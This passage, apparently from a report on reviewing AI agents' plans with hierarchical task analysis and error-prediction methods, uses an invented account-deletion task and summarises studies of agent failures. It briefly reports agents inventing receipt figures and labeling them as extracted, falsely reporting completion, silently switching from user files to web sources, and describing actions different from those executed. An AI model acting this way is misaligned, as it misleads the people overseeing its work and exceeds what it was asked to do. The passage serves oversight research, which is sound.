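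A better prompt could fix both faults, but the agent would still describe the task as it understands it. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) describes an agent's work as nested loops, much like the operations of HTA, in which the agent compares its picture of the situation with a goal, acts, observes the result and updates the picture. The paper distinguishes this picture from the actual state of the environment. If the deletion agent believes that "unused" means "no recent login", it will write that belief into both the hierarchy and the proposed plan, and a reviewer who compares the two will find no discrepancy.

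A second model can attempt the hierarchy, provided that its attempt is independent. *The Default Trap* (2026), a study of how to evaluate agents' plans, used the same model to prepare plans, play the user and review the results, which it acknowledges allows correlated errors. As precautions, the study hid the plan's text and the agent's identity from the reviewing model and used fixed software checks for comparison. A company could take similar precautions by giving a different model the request, the tool descriptions and the permissions, but withholding the agent's list until the hierarchy is complete. Different models may still share a misunderstanding, especially if the request is ambiguous.

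A person can find out things that nobody wrote down, which neither model can do from documents alone. The legal hold in the example comes from a conversation with another department. Annett also notes that people who help check an analysis come to share responsibility for its recommendations. But a careful HTA takes time and skill, and few companies could afford a new one for every run. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* describes even a modest office task as expanding into a tree several levels deep and dozens of loops wide.

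It is probably best to divide the work between people and a model. Aghzal and colleagues prepared their reference subgoals this way. Experts had marked the essential states, gpt-5-nano turned the marks into readable steps, and the researchers corrected the result. They found that the content was usually right, but some steps were badly phrased, incomplete or too specific. For the deletion task, a person could agree with those affected on the top goal and its criteria. A second model could then draft the levels below, and the person could correct the draft before comparing it with the agent's calls. The reliability of such drafts is a separate question.

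The time a person spends writing the hierarchy is easier to justify if the task comes up often. If the company clears out unused accounts every three months, it can reuse the same hierarchy each time after a quick check that the rules and tools haven't changed. For a task that an agent will do only once, and that anyone could undo, the agent's own list may be enough.

### Trials of HTA on agents' plans

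Nobody seems to have published a trial in which reviewers used HTA, by that name, to judge AI agents' plans. None appears among the 2025 and 2026 preprints on agents and task analysis, though a study in an ergonomics journal would be easier to miss.

The closest published use is in *Human Tool*, whose agent uses HTA to divide the work between itself and the user. It calls on the user when a part of the task needs human abilities, private information or the authority to make a decision. In the experiment, 16 people planned trips and another 16 wrote stories, each using one version of the agent that could call on them and one that couldn't. The paper reports better performance and a lower workload with the first version. The versions differed in nothing else, so the results don't show what the task analysis contributed. No participant used the hierarchy to look for faults in a plan.

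A direct trial would not be hard to design. Experimenters could give reviewers a mix of good plans and plans with known omissions. One group would see only the agent's list, a second would also see a hierarchy built from the request, and a third would see the agent's list and a short list of requirements. The third group is needed because much of the benefit might come from stating the goal properly rather than from the hierarchy below it. The experimenters would count how many omissions each group found, how many good plans it rejected and how long it took.

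## Finding errors with the hierarchy

The hierarchy gives a reviewer places to look for errors, though HTA lists no types of error. The hierarchy for the deletion task has 12 bottom-level operations and six goals that the analyst broke down. Each of these goals has its own HTA plan. A reviewer can ask three questions about each operation (on its input, action and feedback), one about each plan and one about each of the six goals. That makes 48 questions, but the reviewer can use the P × C rule to drop those about operations where a failure would do little harm.

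### Questions at each operation

The agent may misread the input. In Annett's account, input problems range from a hard-to-read display to a complex pattern that the operator must interpret before deciding. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of agents that operate desktop applications, describes an agent that had to order a trophy for each award category in a document. The document listed ten categories, but the agent counted nine and successfully ordered nine trophies. In the deletion task, operation 1.1 relies on the date of the last login. If that field is blank for everyone who joined before the company began recording logins, the agent may assume that these customers have never logged in and put active ones on list A.

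When an action fails, the tool may be as much at fault as its user. In *Error by design*, Stanton and Baber retell a case that Chapanis studied in the 1940s, in which pilots who had just landed often retracted the landing gear when they meant to retract the flaps. The two switches were identical and side by side. Chapanis proposed separating them and making them easy to tell apart, or disabling the landing gear switch once the aircraft was on the ground. An agent could make the same kind of mistake if its list of tools contains "remove account", which hides a record, next to "delete account", which erases it.

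A reviewer who checks only the action, which a tool call records fully, can miss mistakes in planning and perception. Hu and colleagues looked for the original mistake in 619 failed runs. They found it in planning or perception in 57.3 percent of the runs, and in execution, such as clicking the wrong button or typing the wrong value, in only 19.1 percent. In the rest, the agent stopped too early or ran out of steps.

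The last question to ask about an operation is whether its feedback could be absent, misleading or late. Annett thinks people commonly underestimate such problems, and that an operator who never learns what a signal means can make serious errors. In one run that Hu and colleagues describe, a command never reached the terminal, which stayed at an empty prompt. The agent concluded that the command was still running and waited 96 times in a row, until it had no steps left. The deletion agent could make the opposite mistake. If the database accepts a deletion at noon but carries it out overnight, the agent may check at five past twelve, find every account still there and send the command again.

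### When the feedback comes late

Annett says delay is especially troublesome when one action has several effects that appear at different times and places. If the agent deletes a subscriber's account by mistake, the next payment may fail at the end of the month, a parcel may sit in the warehouse without an address, and the customer may complain to the support desk. Each of these effects would show up in a different department, and the agent would not see any of them.

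Hu and colleagues measured such delays in six agents, including GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, neither of which is still its maker's newest model. They built long workflows by joining shorter tasks, using the result of each as the input of the next. For each failed run, they identified the root cause, defined as the earliest action that the agent never undid and without which it could still have completed the task. They then looked for the first step at which the error became explicit in the record. The median delay was 17 steps. In 361 runs, or 60 percent of those in which the error became explicit, it did so only at the last step. In another 17 runs it never became explicit.

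One user asked for his usual order from the restaurant chain Sweetgreen. The agent failed to open his order history at step 3, carried on, and gave no clear sign of the error until step 43, when it falsely reported that it had finished. These workflows were designed to let mistakes spread from one part to the next, so errors in ordinary tasks may surface sooner. But mistakes can spread in the deletion task too, because every later call depends on the list from call 1.

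The agents also had trouble recovering. Hu and colleagues put each agent back into its own failed runs, between 0 and 25 steps after the root cause, without telling it that anything was wrong. No agent noticed the error in more than 44 percent of cases at any of these points. Even with three attempts, no agent completed the task from more than 25.5 percent of the starting points. Noticing the error helped only a little. On average, agents succeeded in 15.6 percent of runs when they noticed it and 12.2 percent when they did not. They often identified a problem but left the affected data unchanged or repaired only some of the consequences.

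GPT 5.5 detected the error more often after 25 steps than after 20 (21.0 versus 16.2 percent) but recovered less often (18.9 versus 25.5 percent). The agents had access to only their 20 most recent screenshots, so after 25 steps the one showing the mistake was no longer available. Hu and colleagues suggest that the consequences had become easier to see but the cause harder to trace. The later starting points also include fewer failures, so a different mix of cases may explain part of the difference.

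Before the run, a reviewer can use the hierarchy to look for long delays between an error and its discovery. For each operation, the reviewer asks which later operation would first reveal an error in it. If the query in operation 1.1 wrongly includes paying subscribers, nothing reveals this until operation 2.3, when some of them may reply to the warning. Subscribers who never read the warning would lose their accounts. Checking list A for recent payments before drafting the warning would reveal the error almost at once.

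A check can also come at the right time but test the wrong thing. Many of Hu and colleagues' original workflow checks tested only whether a run's results agreed with one another, so a run could pass with results that were consistent but wrong. Operation 5.1, "check that only the right accounts are gone", has this weakness if the agent compares the deleted accounts with list A. The agent used list A to delete the accounts, so the two would match even if the list contained the wrong accounts.

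After tying their checks to the values from a correct run, the researchers tested them by changing one intermediate value at a time, such as moving a date by a week, and running the workflow again. Of the 11,928 changes that they could detect by any means, the checks along the way caught 4,711 and the final check caught 823. The researchers found the other 6,394 only by comparing the outputs and stored data with those of the correct run. A reviewer of a new task rarely has a correct run, but could add a few test accounts to a copy of the database, such as one with a recent payment and one whose owner objects to deletion, and see whether the agent deletes them.

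### Questions at each HTA plan

An agent can carry out every operation correctly and still fail because it follows the wrong order or applies the wrong condition. Annett connects each of the three main types of plan with its own kinds of error.

Fixed sequences cause few problems if they are short and familiar, but in longer or rarer ones people forget steps. Under plan 2, the agent has to return to the mailbox every day for 14 days. A reviewer should ask what will make it return, whether that is a scheduled job or only a note in its own record of the task. (Whether agents forget for the same reasons as people is a separate question.)

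For selections, Annett lists three errors: applying the wrong rule, applying the right rule to the wrong object, and using a rule that is inadequate. All of them could occur in the deletion task:

- The company deletes trial accounts after 90 days, and the agent applies that limit to full accounts.
- A customer with two accounts objects, and the agent keeps only the one registered to the address the reply came from.
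- A customer writes, "Go ahead, but send me my old invoices first." The rules cover objections and questions, and this is neither.

The last example shows why Annett wants the analysis to specify the rules for every contingency.

Annett associates parallel plans with errors of inattention, distraction and overload. An agent that makes one call at a time can still run into interference, because other people and programs use the same data. Suppose a support employee merges two accounts belonging to the same customer while the agent is waiting for replies. The old account number on the agent's list may now lead to the merged account, which the customer used yesterday. The agent's own steps all run in sequence, so the reviewer has to ask who else can change these records during the two weeks.

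### Questions at each parent goal

For each goal that the analyst broke down, the reviewer asks whether it could remain unmet even if everything below it succeeded. This is the same test of exhaustiveness described earlier. For example, under goal 4, "delete the accounts", the agent checks each account and deletes those that still qualify. Even if every call succeeds, the accounts will reappear by morning if a nightly job copies customers back from the mailing system. Someone would also have to remove those customers from the mailing system, and the hierarchy has no operation for that.

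It makes sense to ask this question first, because a reviewer cannot ask about the input or feedback of an operation that nobody has written down. It is also the hardest question, and it has no natural end, since a reviewer can always think of another way for a goal to fail. Annett tells analysts to ask what might happen as well as what should happen, but the P × C rule limits which possibilities they need to consider. A reviewer could leave out an earthquake at the data centre, but should include the nightly job, which would undo the agent's work every time.

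### Auditing the deletion task

The table applies these questions to four faults in the agent's proposed plan. The last column gives a judgment on whether a reader would have found each fault by reading only the eight lines.

| Fault | Question that exposes it | Visible in the flat list? |
|---|---|---|
| Call 7 deletes list A instead of list B. | Operation 4.2: could the action reach the wrong accounts? | Yes, if the reader follows the letters |
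| Nobody tries to restore an account from the backup. | Goal 3: if the export succeeds, can the company reverse the deletion? | No |
| The agent takes the backup 14 days too early. | Plan 0: what can change between one step and the next? | The order is visible, but it looks harmless |
| No step excludes accounts under legal hold. | Goal 1: could the list still contain an account that must stay? | No |

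A reviewer can find the wrong list without a hierarchy. Even with one, a hurried reviewer might see "delete the accounts" under operation 4.2, find call 7 beside it and move on without noticing the wrong list.

The question at goal 3 exposes the missing test of the backup, and so does asking what feedback would show that the export in operation 3.1 had worked. "Export complete" shows only that a file exists. This overlap is useful because a reviewer who answers one question carelessly may still catch the fault with the other.

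The timing of the backup is harder to judge because the flat list shows when the agent exports the data but not what the data will be needed for.

The whole procedure is limited by what the reviewer knows. The question at goal 1 can lead a reviewer to the right answer, but one who had never heard of legal holds could reply in good faith that the list was fine.

By this count, the flat list clearly shows one of the four faults. But the example was invented to illustrate the method, so it cannot show how often a hierarchy would expose faults in real plans.

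### SHERPA and human HAZOP

Established methods of error prediction replace the general question "could the action fail?" with a list of error modes, the general forms that a failure can take. One of the best known is SHERPA, the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach, which D. E. Embrey presented at a conference on nuclear power in 1986. As Stanton and Baber describe it, the analyst takes each bottom-level operation of a finished HTA and assigns it to one of five types. The type determines which error modes to consider. The deletion task has operations of every type:

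| Type | Operation | A credible error |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 4.2 Delete the account | The agent deletes the wrong account. |
| Retrieval | 2.3 Collect the replies | It reads only the first page of the mailbox. |
| Checking | 4.1 Check again for activity, objections and holds | It skips the check. |
| Selection | 2.4 Update the list | It keeps the wrong one of two customers with the same name. |
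| Information communication | 2.2 Send the warning to the owners | It leaves out the deadline. |

For each credible error, the analyst describes the error and its consequence. The analyst then considers whether a later step could correct it, how likely and how critical the error is, and what might prevent it. For example, if the agent deletes the wrong account, a customer loses it. The company could recover by restoring the backup, and could prevent the error by comparing the lists first. To judge whether recovery is possible, the analyst has to look beyond operation 4.2 to the rest of the hierarchy, where operation 3.2 establishes whether the backup works.

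SHERPA depends on the HTA to supply the right operations. A reviewer who applied the same error modes to the agent's eight calls would probably find the wrong list in call 7, because "done to the wrong object" is one of the action error modes. The mode "too early" might also reveal the problem with the backup. But no error mode would reveal that nobody excludes accounts under legal hold, because the eight calls don't include that step and "omitted" applies only to a step that someone expected.

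The list of error modes can also produce too many suggestions. According to Stanton and Baber, SHERPA associates up to ten error modes with each action, and novices tend to include too many to be safe. With ten modes for each of its 12 operations, the deletion task would have 120 possible errors. If a reviewer reported them all, whoever had to fix them would soon stop paying attention.

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is a similar method in which a team uses a set of guide words. Engineers originally applied words such as "no" and "more" to the flows in a chemical plant, to consider how each could depart from the design. In a human HAZOP, the team applies them to the steps of a procedure. In The Petro Solutions' *Guide to Procedural and Human HAZOP*, "no action" prompts the team to ask whether someone might miss the step, the hardware might fail, or the action might be impossible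 because the system is not ready. "More action" prompts them to ask whether the operator might do more than intended. For operation 4.2, "more action" could lead someone to ask whether deleting an account also deletes its invoices, which the finance department must keep.

The guide lets the team treat a group of tasks and subtasks as a single node. With an HTA, the team can choose that node from any level of the hierarchy. At operation 3.1, "no action" means that the export did not run. At goal 3, it means that the company has no way to reverse the deletion, perhaps because it has decided that it isn't allowed to keep a copy. The second possibility is more serious, and a team that reviewed only the bottom-level operations might never discuss it.

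### Pairing the hierarchy with the machine's states

SHERPA and human HAZOP cover the operator's side of the task. Annett points out that HTA gives a recipe for getting something done, but success also depends on the environment and the abilities of whoever does it. Task analysis for error identification (TAFEI) adds a model of the machine. Baber and Stanton developed it for designing consumer products that tolerate errors.

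The analyst draws a diagram of the states that the machine can be in, links it to the HTA, and then fills in a table of every possible move from one state to another. Stanton and Baber classify each move as impossible, legal or illegal. An impossible move is one that nobody can make. A legal move is one that people can make and that agrees with the HTA's description of error-free performance. An illegal move is possible but doesn't lead to the desired outcome. Here is a small version for a single account, where "kept" means that the owner has objected or used the account, or that it is under legal hold:

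| From | To warned | To kept | To deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused | Legal | Legal | Illegal |
| Warned | – | Legal | Legal after 14 days |
| Kept | Illegal | – | Illegal |
| Deleted | Illegal | Unknown | – |

The state diagram shows only what the software allows, and the deletion tool accepts any account number it receives. The HTA is needed to show that deleting a warned account after 14 days is part of the task, while deleting a kept account is an error.

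Call 7 would move some accounts from "kept" to "deleted". In TAFEI, the analyst then asks how to change the design to prevent this. If the database blocked the deletion of any account marked as kept, the move would be impossible whichever list the agent used. This is the same remedy as disabling the landing gear switch while the plane is on the ground. The entry "unknown" is for restoring a deleted account that the company wants back. Someone has to try the backup to find out whether that is possible.

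The table covers only the states the analyst thought of. It has no state for "restored, but with the old delivery address", so it would not reveal that the backup was two weeks too old. A customer database may also connect to payment, delivery and mailing systems, which have their own states, and the number of moves to check rises roughly with the square of the number of states.

Stanton and Baber describe SHERPA as divergent, because it generates possibilities at every step, and TAFEI as convergent, because the machine limits what can happen. An earlier study of ticket machines on the London Underground illustrates the difference. An expert using SHERPA predicted 12 types of error, nine of which occurred in more than 300 purchases. With TAFEI, the expert predicted ten, and all ten occurred. Only two analysts took part, so the study is weak evidence of how others would perform.

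Stanton and Baber later gave larger groups the simpler task of predicting the errors people would make when buying a chocolate bar from a vending machine. One group of 36 students used their own judgement after a lecture and a video on human error, while two more groups of 36 used SHERPA and TAFEI respectively. The researchers compared the predictions with nine types of error they had observed in 75 purchases. Students using either method predicted more of these errors than students using their own judgement. The SHERPA group predicted the most, but also made more false predictions than the TAFEI group.

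The result supports using a structured method, but doesn't isolate the contribution of the hierarchy. Students in the SHERPA and TAFEI groups had an extra hour of training and received a finished HTA, which the others did not. Nor did they have to build the HTA themselves, which is the part where a reviewer of an agent's plan is most likely to leave something out. (How closely analysts agree with one another is a matter for later.)

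### A proposal for mixed human and AI work

A person's review of an agent's work is itself a step that can fail. Human Reliability's *AI Agents and Human Performance* proposes extending SHERPA to tasks that people and AI systems share. Human Reliability is a consultancy that analyses safety-critical tasks for industry, and it published the article on the website where it offers its services. The author, Dominic Furniss, says he supplied the ideas and examples and Claude helped structure and draft the text.

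The first change is to show in the HTA who does each step. In Furniss's example, an operator checks a reading and adjusts a valve, and a supervisor approves the change. With an AI system, these three steps become seven. The system monitors the reading and alerts the operator, who reviews its recommendation and then confirms or overrides it. The system adjusts the valve, the operator monitors the result, and the supervisor reviews the system's log and approves it. People do four of the seven steps, and an analyst can look for errors in each.

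In the deletion task, this would mean adding "approve the list" between goals 3 and 4 and assigning it to a person. The reviewer can then examine that operation like any other. Its input is a list of 400 accounts, which may be too long to read. Its action is a click, and its feedback may never arrive, because nobody tells the approver which customers complained afterwards.

The second change adds three groups of failures to SHERPA's usual error modes. One covers failures of the AI system, such as invented facts, wrong calculations and bias from training data. Furniss mentions a system that was asked to find patterns in incident reports and returned hundreds of "glass-related" incidents, most or all of which only involved equipment with glass parts. Another group covers failures in how people and the system interact, such as a person trusting a wrong recommendation, losing a skill through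 lack of practice or failing to take over when the system breaks down. The last covers faults in the design of the work, such as giving a person an impossible monitoring task.

Unlike SHERPA's error modes, these lists mix errors with their possible causes. "The agent deletes the wrong account" describes what goes wrong at a particular operation, while "training bias" is one possible cause of an error. Stanton and Baber make a similar distinction between classifying what has happened and explaining why. A reviewer checking operation 1.1 would find it easier to ask whether the query could return the wrong accounts than whether the model that wrote it was biased. The failures of interaction are more useful because they draw the reviewer's attention to the approval step, which an analysis of the agent alone would leave out.

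There is little evidence for the proposal. Human Reliability doesn't report a test of the extended method, or even a complete analysis made with it. It does cite well-known work on automation, including Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which argued that automation turns operators into monitors, a role people perform poorly.

Its main case comes from a research project in intensive care units. Nurses sometimes broke hospital rules by giving urgent medicine without a prescription when no doctor was available. They did so mainly when they were experienced and the drug was relatively safe, for example because the patient was already taking it. An AI system based on the rules might have blocked them and delayed treatment. The researchers considered letting nurses record such a decision in the system, which would flag it for a doctor to authorise. The nurses said nobody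 could build this in, because managers would forbid the practice if they learned of it.

The case supports finding out how people really work before automating their tasks, but it does not show that the new lists of failures help an analyst to predict errors. How people really work could also matter in the deletion task. Customers who dislike email may phone the support desk and ask to keep their accounts, and an employee may write their names in a private spreadsheet that no manager has approved. The agent would never see those objections, which would appear in neither the request nor the tool descriptions. A reviewer would have to ask the employee, who might have good reasons for not answering.

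## Reconstructing a hierarchy from a record of tool calls

A record of tool calls lists the calls in the order the agent made them. The reviewer has to work out what each call was for, where one subgoal ended and the next began, and what rule governed the order. A reviewer checking a plan before the run can instead start from the request and look for the calls that would meet each goal.

The tool calls have no field for their goals. *When to Intervene?* (2026), a study of agents' errors, defines a trace in a way that excludes even the goal of the whole task.

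The order of the calls does little to narrow down the possible hierarchies. Even if every group consists of neighbouring calls and every goal has at least two parts, five calls can be grouped into 45 different hierarchies, and ten calls into 103,049. These figures are for the groupings alone and leave out the different ways to name the goals.

### One trace, two hierarchies

Suppose the deletion agent departs from its proposed plan, and its trace begins like this:

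```
Day 1    1  query_accounts(unused for 2 years)      → 400 accounts
Day 1    2  export_accounts(those 400)              → accounts.csv
Day 1    3  write_file(warning.txt)                 → saved
Day 1    4  send_email(400 addresses, warning.txt)  → all accepted
Day 15   5  query_accounts(unused for 2 years)      → 407 accounts
```

At least two hierarchies fit these calls:

```
Hierarchy A
0  Remove the unused accounts
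   1  Find the unused accounts ................ call 1
   2  Make the deletion reversible ............ call 2
   3  Warn the owners
      3.1  Draft the warning .................. call 3
      3.2  Send it ............................ call 4
   4  Check which accounts are still unused ... call 5

Hierarchy B
0  Remove the unused accounts
   1  Warn the owners
      1.1  Find out whom to warn .............. call 1
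      1.2  Get their addresses ................ call 2
      1.3  Draft the warning .................. call 3
      1.4  Send it ............................ call 4
   2  Find the accounts to delete ............. call 5
```

In hierarchy A, the export is a backup and the second query is a check. In hierarchy B, the export is an address list and the second query produces the list for deletion.

Whether the agent is checking its original list or making a new one affects which accounts it may delete. Suppose 12 owners logged in after the warning and 19 other accounts passed the two-year mark during the wait, raising the total from 400 to 407. An agent that is checking its original list should consider only the 388 accounts that appear in both results. An agent that is making a new list may delete all 407, including 19 whose owners never received a warning. The agent may also have no usable backup.

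The trace contains some of the evidence for whether the export was a backup or part of the mailing. An export of complete records could be a backup, but a file with just names and email addresses could only have been for the mailing. The source of the addresses in call 4 is also evidence. If the first query returned no addresses, the agent probably took them from the exported file. Wu and colleagues convert traces into graphs that show such links, with tool calls as actions and their inputs and outputs as data. Even with these links, the agent may have used the file for both purposes, in which case two operations share a call.

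Later calls are more informative because they show whether the agent compares the two lists, treating the second query as a check, or just passes all 407 accounts to the deletion tool. This evidence comes too late for a reviewer who wants to prevent the deletion, so it may be better to run the task on a copy of the database and make the export fail. An agent that wanted a backup should try again or stop before deleting anything, while one that wanted addresses should look for them elsewhere and carry on. An agent might do neither, and the result of one test run would not prove what it had intended in another.

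The reviewer doesn't always need to know why the agent exported the file. To judge whether the company can reverse the deletion, the reviewer only has to check whether the file can restore an account. The agent's goals matter more when the reviewer wants to predict its next call or correct the misunderstanding behind a mistake.

An HTA plan is even harder to recover, because the trace of a single run is a sequence of steps that shows only one path through the plan. If no customer objects, the trace doesn't show how the agent would handle an objection. Branches and loops are common in office automation. *From Review to Reuse* analysed 10,803 public templates from n8n, a platform for building automated workflows, and found that only 17 percent were purely sequential and 24 percent contained a loop.

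Comparing several runs can reveal some of the conditions. The system built by Wu and colleagues places the graphs of different runs on one canvas and aligns their shared tools, data and dependencies. If the agent calls an extra tool only in the runs where a customer objected, an analyst can guess at the rule. The comparison can't reveal conditions that never arose in the recorded runs.

### How systems infer the levels

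Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, built hierarchies from the bottom up to compare how people and agents did the same 16 work tasks. They recorded 48 runs by people and 64 by agents. The people's runs averaged 981 mouse and keyboard actions, even after the researchers merged repeated key presses and scrolling.

Their program cuts a recording wherever the screen changes sharply, for example when someone switches from a browser to a code editor. A language model then joins neighbouring pieces that seem to belong together, so that adjusting a column, making the header bold and adding borders become one step, "apply formatting to data sheet". The model names a goal for each step and summarises those goals into higher ones, up to the whole task. Because the model joins only neighbouring pieces, it would probably show 14 daily checks of a mailbox as separate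 steps if the agent did other work in between, whereas an analyst using HTA would write one operation with a loop.

To test the hierarchies, Wang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 3.7 judge whether the actions in each step matched the stated goal. It classified 95.6 percent of the agents' steps as matching. The same model had also named the goals, but the researchers found substantial agreement between its judgements and those of people.

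A high score of this kind doesn't rule out a serious error. In one task, an agent had to copy figures from pictures of receipts into a spreadsheet. It couldn't read the pictures, so it made up plausible figures. The reconstructed step was labeled "create a Python script to extract data from 5 receipts just viewed". Wang and colleagues found that labels often just restated the user's instruction like this, because agents rarely stated when they departed from it. In the deletion task, a model might label call 2 "back up the accounts" because the request mentioned a backup, even if the file contained only addresses.

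How high in the hierarchy a reviewer states the goal also affects what they can see. Another agent in the study had to write a report from company filings supplied by the user. When it had trouble extracting figures from the files, it searched for the filings on the web instead. If the reviewer states the goal as "obtain the company's figures", both actions fit and the switch looks harmless. With "read the figures from the supplied files", the reviewer can see that the agent changed its source, which could be a serious problem if the user's files were newer or private.

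A hierarchy that looks like a person's is weak evidence that an agent did the work well. The people and agents in the study shared 83 percent of their steps and almost always did those steps in the same order, yet the agents' success rates were 32.5 to 49.5 percent lower. Their methods differed more at the next level down, where the agents wrote programs for jobs that people did in spreadsheets or slide editors. A reviewer who compared only the upper levels would have missed the gap in success, though it may have narrowed since, as the agents were from 2025.

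*DiLLS* (Sheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) takes a more direct approach and questions the agents. The tool is for developers of systems in which one coordinating agent gives work to several others. It prompts the system to report its plan, the status of each part, whether it is making progress and why it has changed course. The developer can then read the run at three levels adapted from Activity Theory, a framework for studying human behaviour. The activity level shows successive plans and their outcomes, the action level shows the steps taken towards one part of a plan, and the operation level shows the detailed logs. "Operation" here means only a concrete step, which is narrower than its meaning in HTA.

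Asking an agent for its goal can bring out reasons that the ordinary log omits, but the answer may be wrong. One developer who tried DiLLS saw that an agent had reported progress after revising its plan. It had only found the web address of an article that it had already found under the old plan, again without retrieving the information it needed. The report gave the developer a claim to check, and after opening the details she concluded that the agent had not taken its earlier results into account.

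Trace2Flow, the system presented in *From Review to Reuse*, reconstructs a workflow graph in three stages. In the first, called grounding, it matches the tool calls in the trace to a catalogue of known operations. Each entry specifies the operation's expected inputs and outputs and includes an example output from the run. In the second stage, a language model reads the user's prompt, the trace and these entries, and writes an intermediate description of the workflow. For example, `list_1.files` in this description means that a later step uses the files found by the step `list_1`. In the third stage, a compiler turns the description into boxes and arrows. It checks that every step mentioned exists and that each output is of a kind the next step can accept. If a check fails, the model gets one more attempt.

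For the five-call fragment, the compiler could catch an arrow from a step that doesn't exist, or one that passes the text of the warning to a tool that takes accounts. If both the query and the exported file contained the addresses, it could not determine which one the agent took them from. Grounding restricts the model to operations that match calls in the trace, which makes an invented step less likely, but the model still has to infer how data passed between them. Since it also reads the prompt, it might draw the connection that the user asked for instead of the one the agent made.

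*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) describes a report that could also help with doubtful labels. The report sets out what the agent committed to doing and the evidence available for it, which comes close to HTA's pairing of goals and feedback. For the deletion task, it could put "warn all the owners" next to "the mail server accepted 400 messages", and the reader could see that the second does not establish that the first was done. The method assumes that the trace contains enough information to reconstruct the agent's behaviour, but that information may not include the purpose of a call such as the export.

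*Annotrace* (2026) describes a workbench for people who label traces by hand. It notes that traces contain nested units, such as a delegated task with its own decisions and tool calls, and that the usual software for recording and displaying agent runs is not designed for structured annotation. In the workbench, a model proposes a set of questions, which both it and the human annotator answer. If they give different purposes for the export, the analyst knows to check that call again.

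### Actions that differ from their descriptions

An agent can mislabel an action even when it writes the label at the time. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) observed eight people checking five tasks carried out by commercial agents. The most common error was a mismatch between the action the agent listed and the one it executed. While planning a trip, for instance, an agent listed a click on July 4th as the start date, but the screenshot showed July 9th selected. Anyone who built a hierarchy from the list of actions would have recorded a correct step.

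Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw a similar case when a participant in their first study used a web agent to order a pizza with side dishes. According to the log, the agent had added three items to the cart. The participant believed this, but the cart in the browser contained only two.

These agents clicked and typed on web pages, where the wrong button may be a few pixels from the right one. A database call is less prone to this mismatch because the trace contains the exact arguments the agent sent. The agent's description can still differ from those arguments. For example, the deletion agent might write "deleting the accounts on list B" and pass list A. The reviewer should therefore use the arguments to establish what the agent did and treat the description only as a clue to what it intended. Here, comparing the two suggests that the agent confused the lists and didn't just forget the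 objections.

When a mistake would be serious, the reviewer also has to look at the database itself. The reviewer can easily check a pizza order in the same way, by opening the cart.

### Judging runs with and without a graph

*From Review to Reuse* tested whether Trace2Flow's graphs help people judge a finished run. All 20 participants used AI agents at least weekly, and seven had recently worked with workflow-automation tools. The researchers gave agents several versions of a prompt for each task and selected recorded runs that contained an error. In two of the four main tasks, the prompt was wrong or incomplete, and in the other two the agent failed to do what the prompt asked.

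Each participant worked through two or three tasks, which gave 46 sessions. In half of them, the participant saw a chat with the agent's progress and results. In the other half, the participant could also open the graph and inspect the inputs and outputs of each step. The participant then decided whether the agent had succeeded at the task.

Participants judged the run correctly in 15 of 23 sessions with the graph (65 percent) and in 7 of 23 without it (30 percent). With the graph, they correctly answered an average of 82 percent of the questions about how the agent had carried out the task, compared with 57 percent without it. They recalled 94 percent of the main steps with the graph and 78 percent without it.

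The benefit varied with the type of error:

| Error in the run | Correct without the graph | Correct with the graph |
|---|---|---|
| News articles on the wanted topic and the rest went to each other's destinations. | 1 of 6 (17%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| The prompt omitted a separate sheet for non-fiction books. | 4 of 6 (67%) | 5 of 5 (100%) |
| The agent read the existing customer reviews but did not use them to filter out old ones. | 0 of 5 (0%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
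| The agent accepted a fictional place in a CV as a location in Europe. | 2 of 6 (33%) | 3 of 6 (50%) |

The graph showed the misrouted articles as two arrows leading to the wrong places. The missing sheet was also easy to see, because only two of the three sheets had branches. One participant reasoned, "There should be a third branch." With the customer reviews, most participants overlooked the clue, which was a missing connection between two steps that were both present. The graph was almost no help with the CV, because its structure was the same whether the place was real or fictional.

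This evidence suggests that a graph might help a reviewer notice that the deletion agent uses list A after making list B. It probably wouldn't help the reviewer decide whether "please don't touch anything until March" counts as an objection, because that requires reading the message.

How participants used the graph also mattered. The researchers watched the screen recordings and noted when someone compared different sources, such as the prompt and the output. They called this cross-checking.

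| What the participant did | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| None of these checks | 0 of 3 |
| Checked only the output | 1 of 10 |
| Checked only the graph | 0 of 2 |
| Checked the output and the graph separately | 4 of 8 |
| Cross-checked without a graph | 6 of 10 |
| Cross-checked with a graph | 11 of 13 |

Two sessions are too few to show that the graph is useless by itself, but the result is unsurprising. In the tasks with faulty prompts, the graph could accurately show an agent doing exactly what it was told. To see the error, participants had to compare the graph with what the user really wanted, which was described in the workplace scenario but not in the graph.

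Participants chose whether to cross-check, so part of its apparent benefit may come from more careful people being more likely both to cross-check and to judge correctly. Cross-checking was successful in 60 percent of sessions without a graph and 85 percent of sessions with one, so a reviewer without a graph can still gain something by putting the request, the calls and the results side by side.

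A more serious gap is that every run in the experiment contained an error, so someone who rejected everything would have scored 100 percent. It is therefore unclear how much the graph helped people tell good runs from bad ones and how much it just made them more suspicious. A company would want to know this before using such graphs, because a reviewer who rejects every run saves no work.

Participants with the graph could see the inputs and outputs of individual steps, while those with only the chat saw the progress and the final result. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from the additional information rather than its arrangement. The researchers had refined Trace2Flow on the same tasks they used in the study, so the graphs may have been better than those it would produce for unfamiliar tasks.

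The study gives some reason to expect that showing structure helps reviewers, but it tested a workflow graph after a run, so it doesn't show how much an HTA would help before one. An HTA of the news task would have included the goal that relevant articles reach the right readers, which might have made the misrouting more obvious. It would also have been longer and less familiar to most participants.

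Sheng and colleagues compared DiLLS with a chronological log, which is closer to an ordinary trace. Twelve developers of multi-agent systems each diagnosed two failed runs, one with DiLLS and one with the log. They had 20 minutes per run and reported an average of 3.67 failures with DiLLS and 2.25 with the log. The advantage was clearest for poor planning and skipped actions, which are hard to see when reading one entry at a time. One developer said he had never realised that an agent could skip a task.

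There was no list of correct answers to check these reports against, though the developers had to give evidence for each one. Three developers reviewed each run in each condition, and all three found the same failure in 58 percent of cases with DiLLS, compared with 20 percent with the log. But DiLLS marks actions as failed or stalled, so the developers may have agreed more often partly because they all saw the same marks. If the agent had wrongly marked an action as complete, they might all have missed the same failure.

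### How reviewers search a trace

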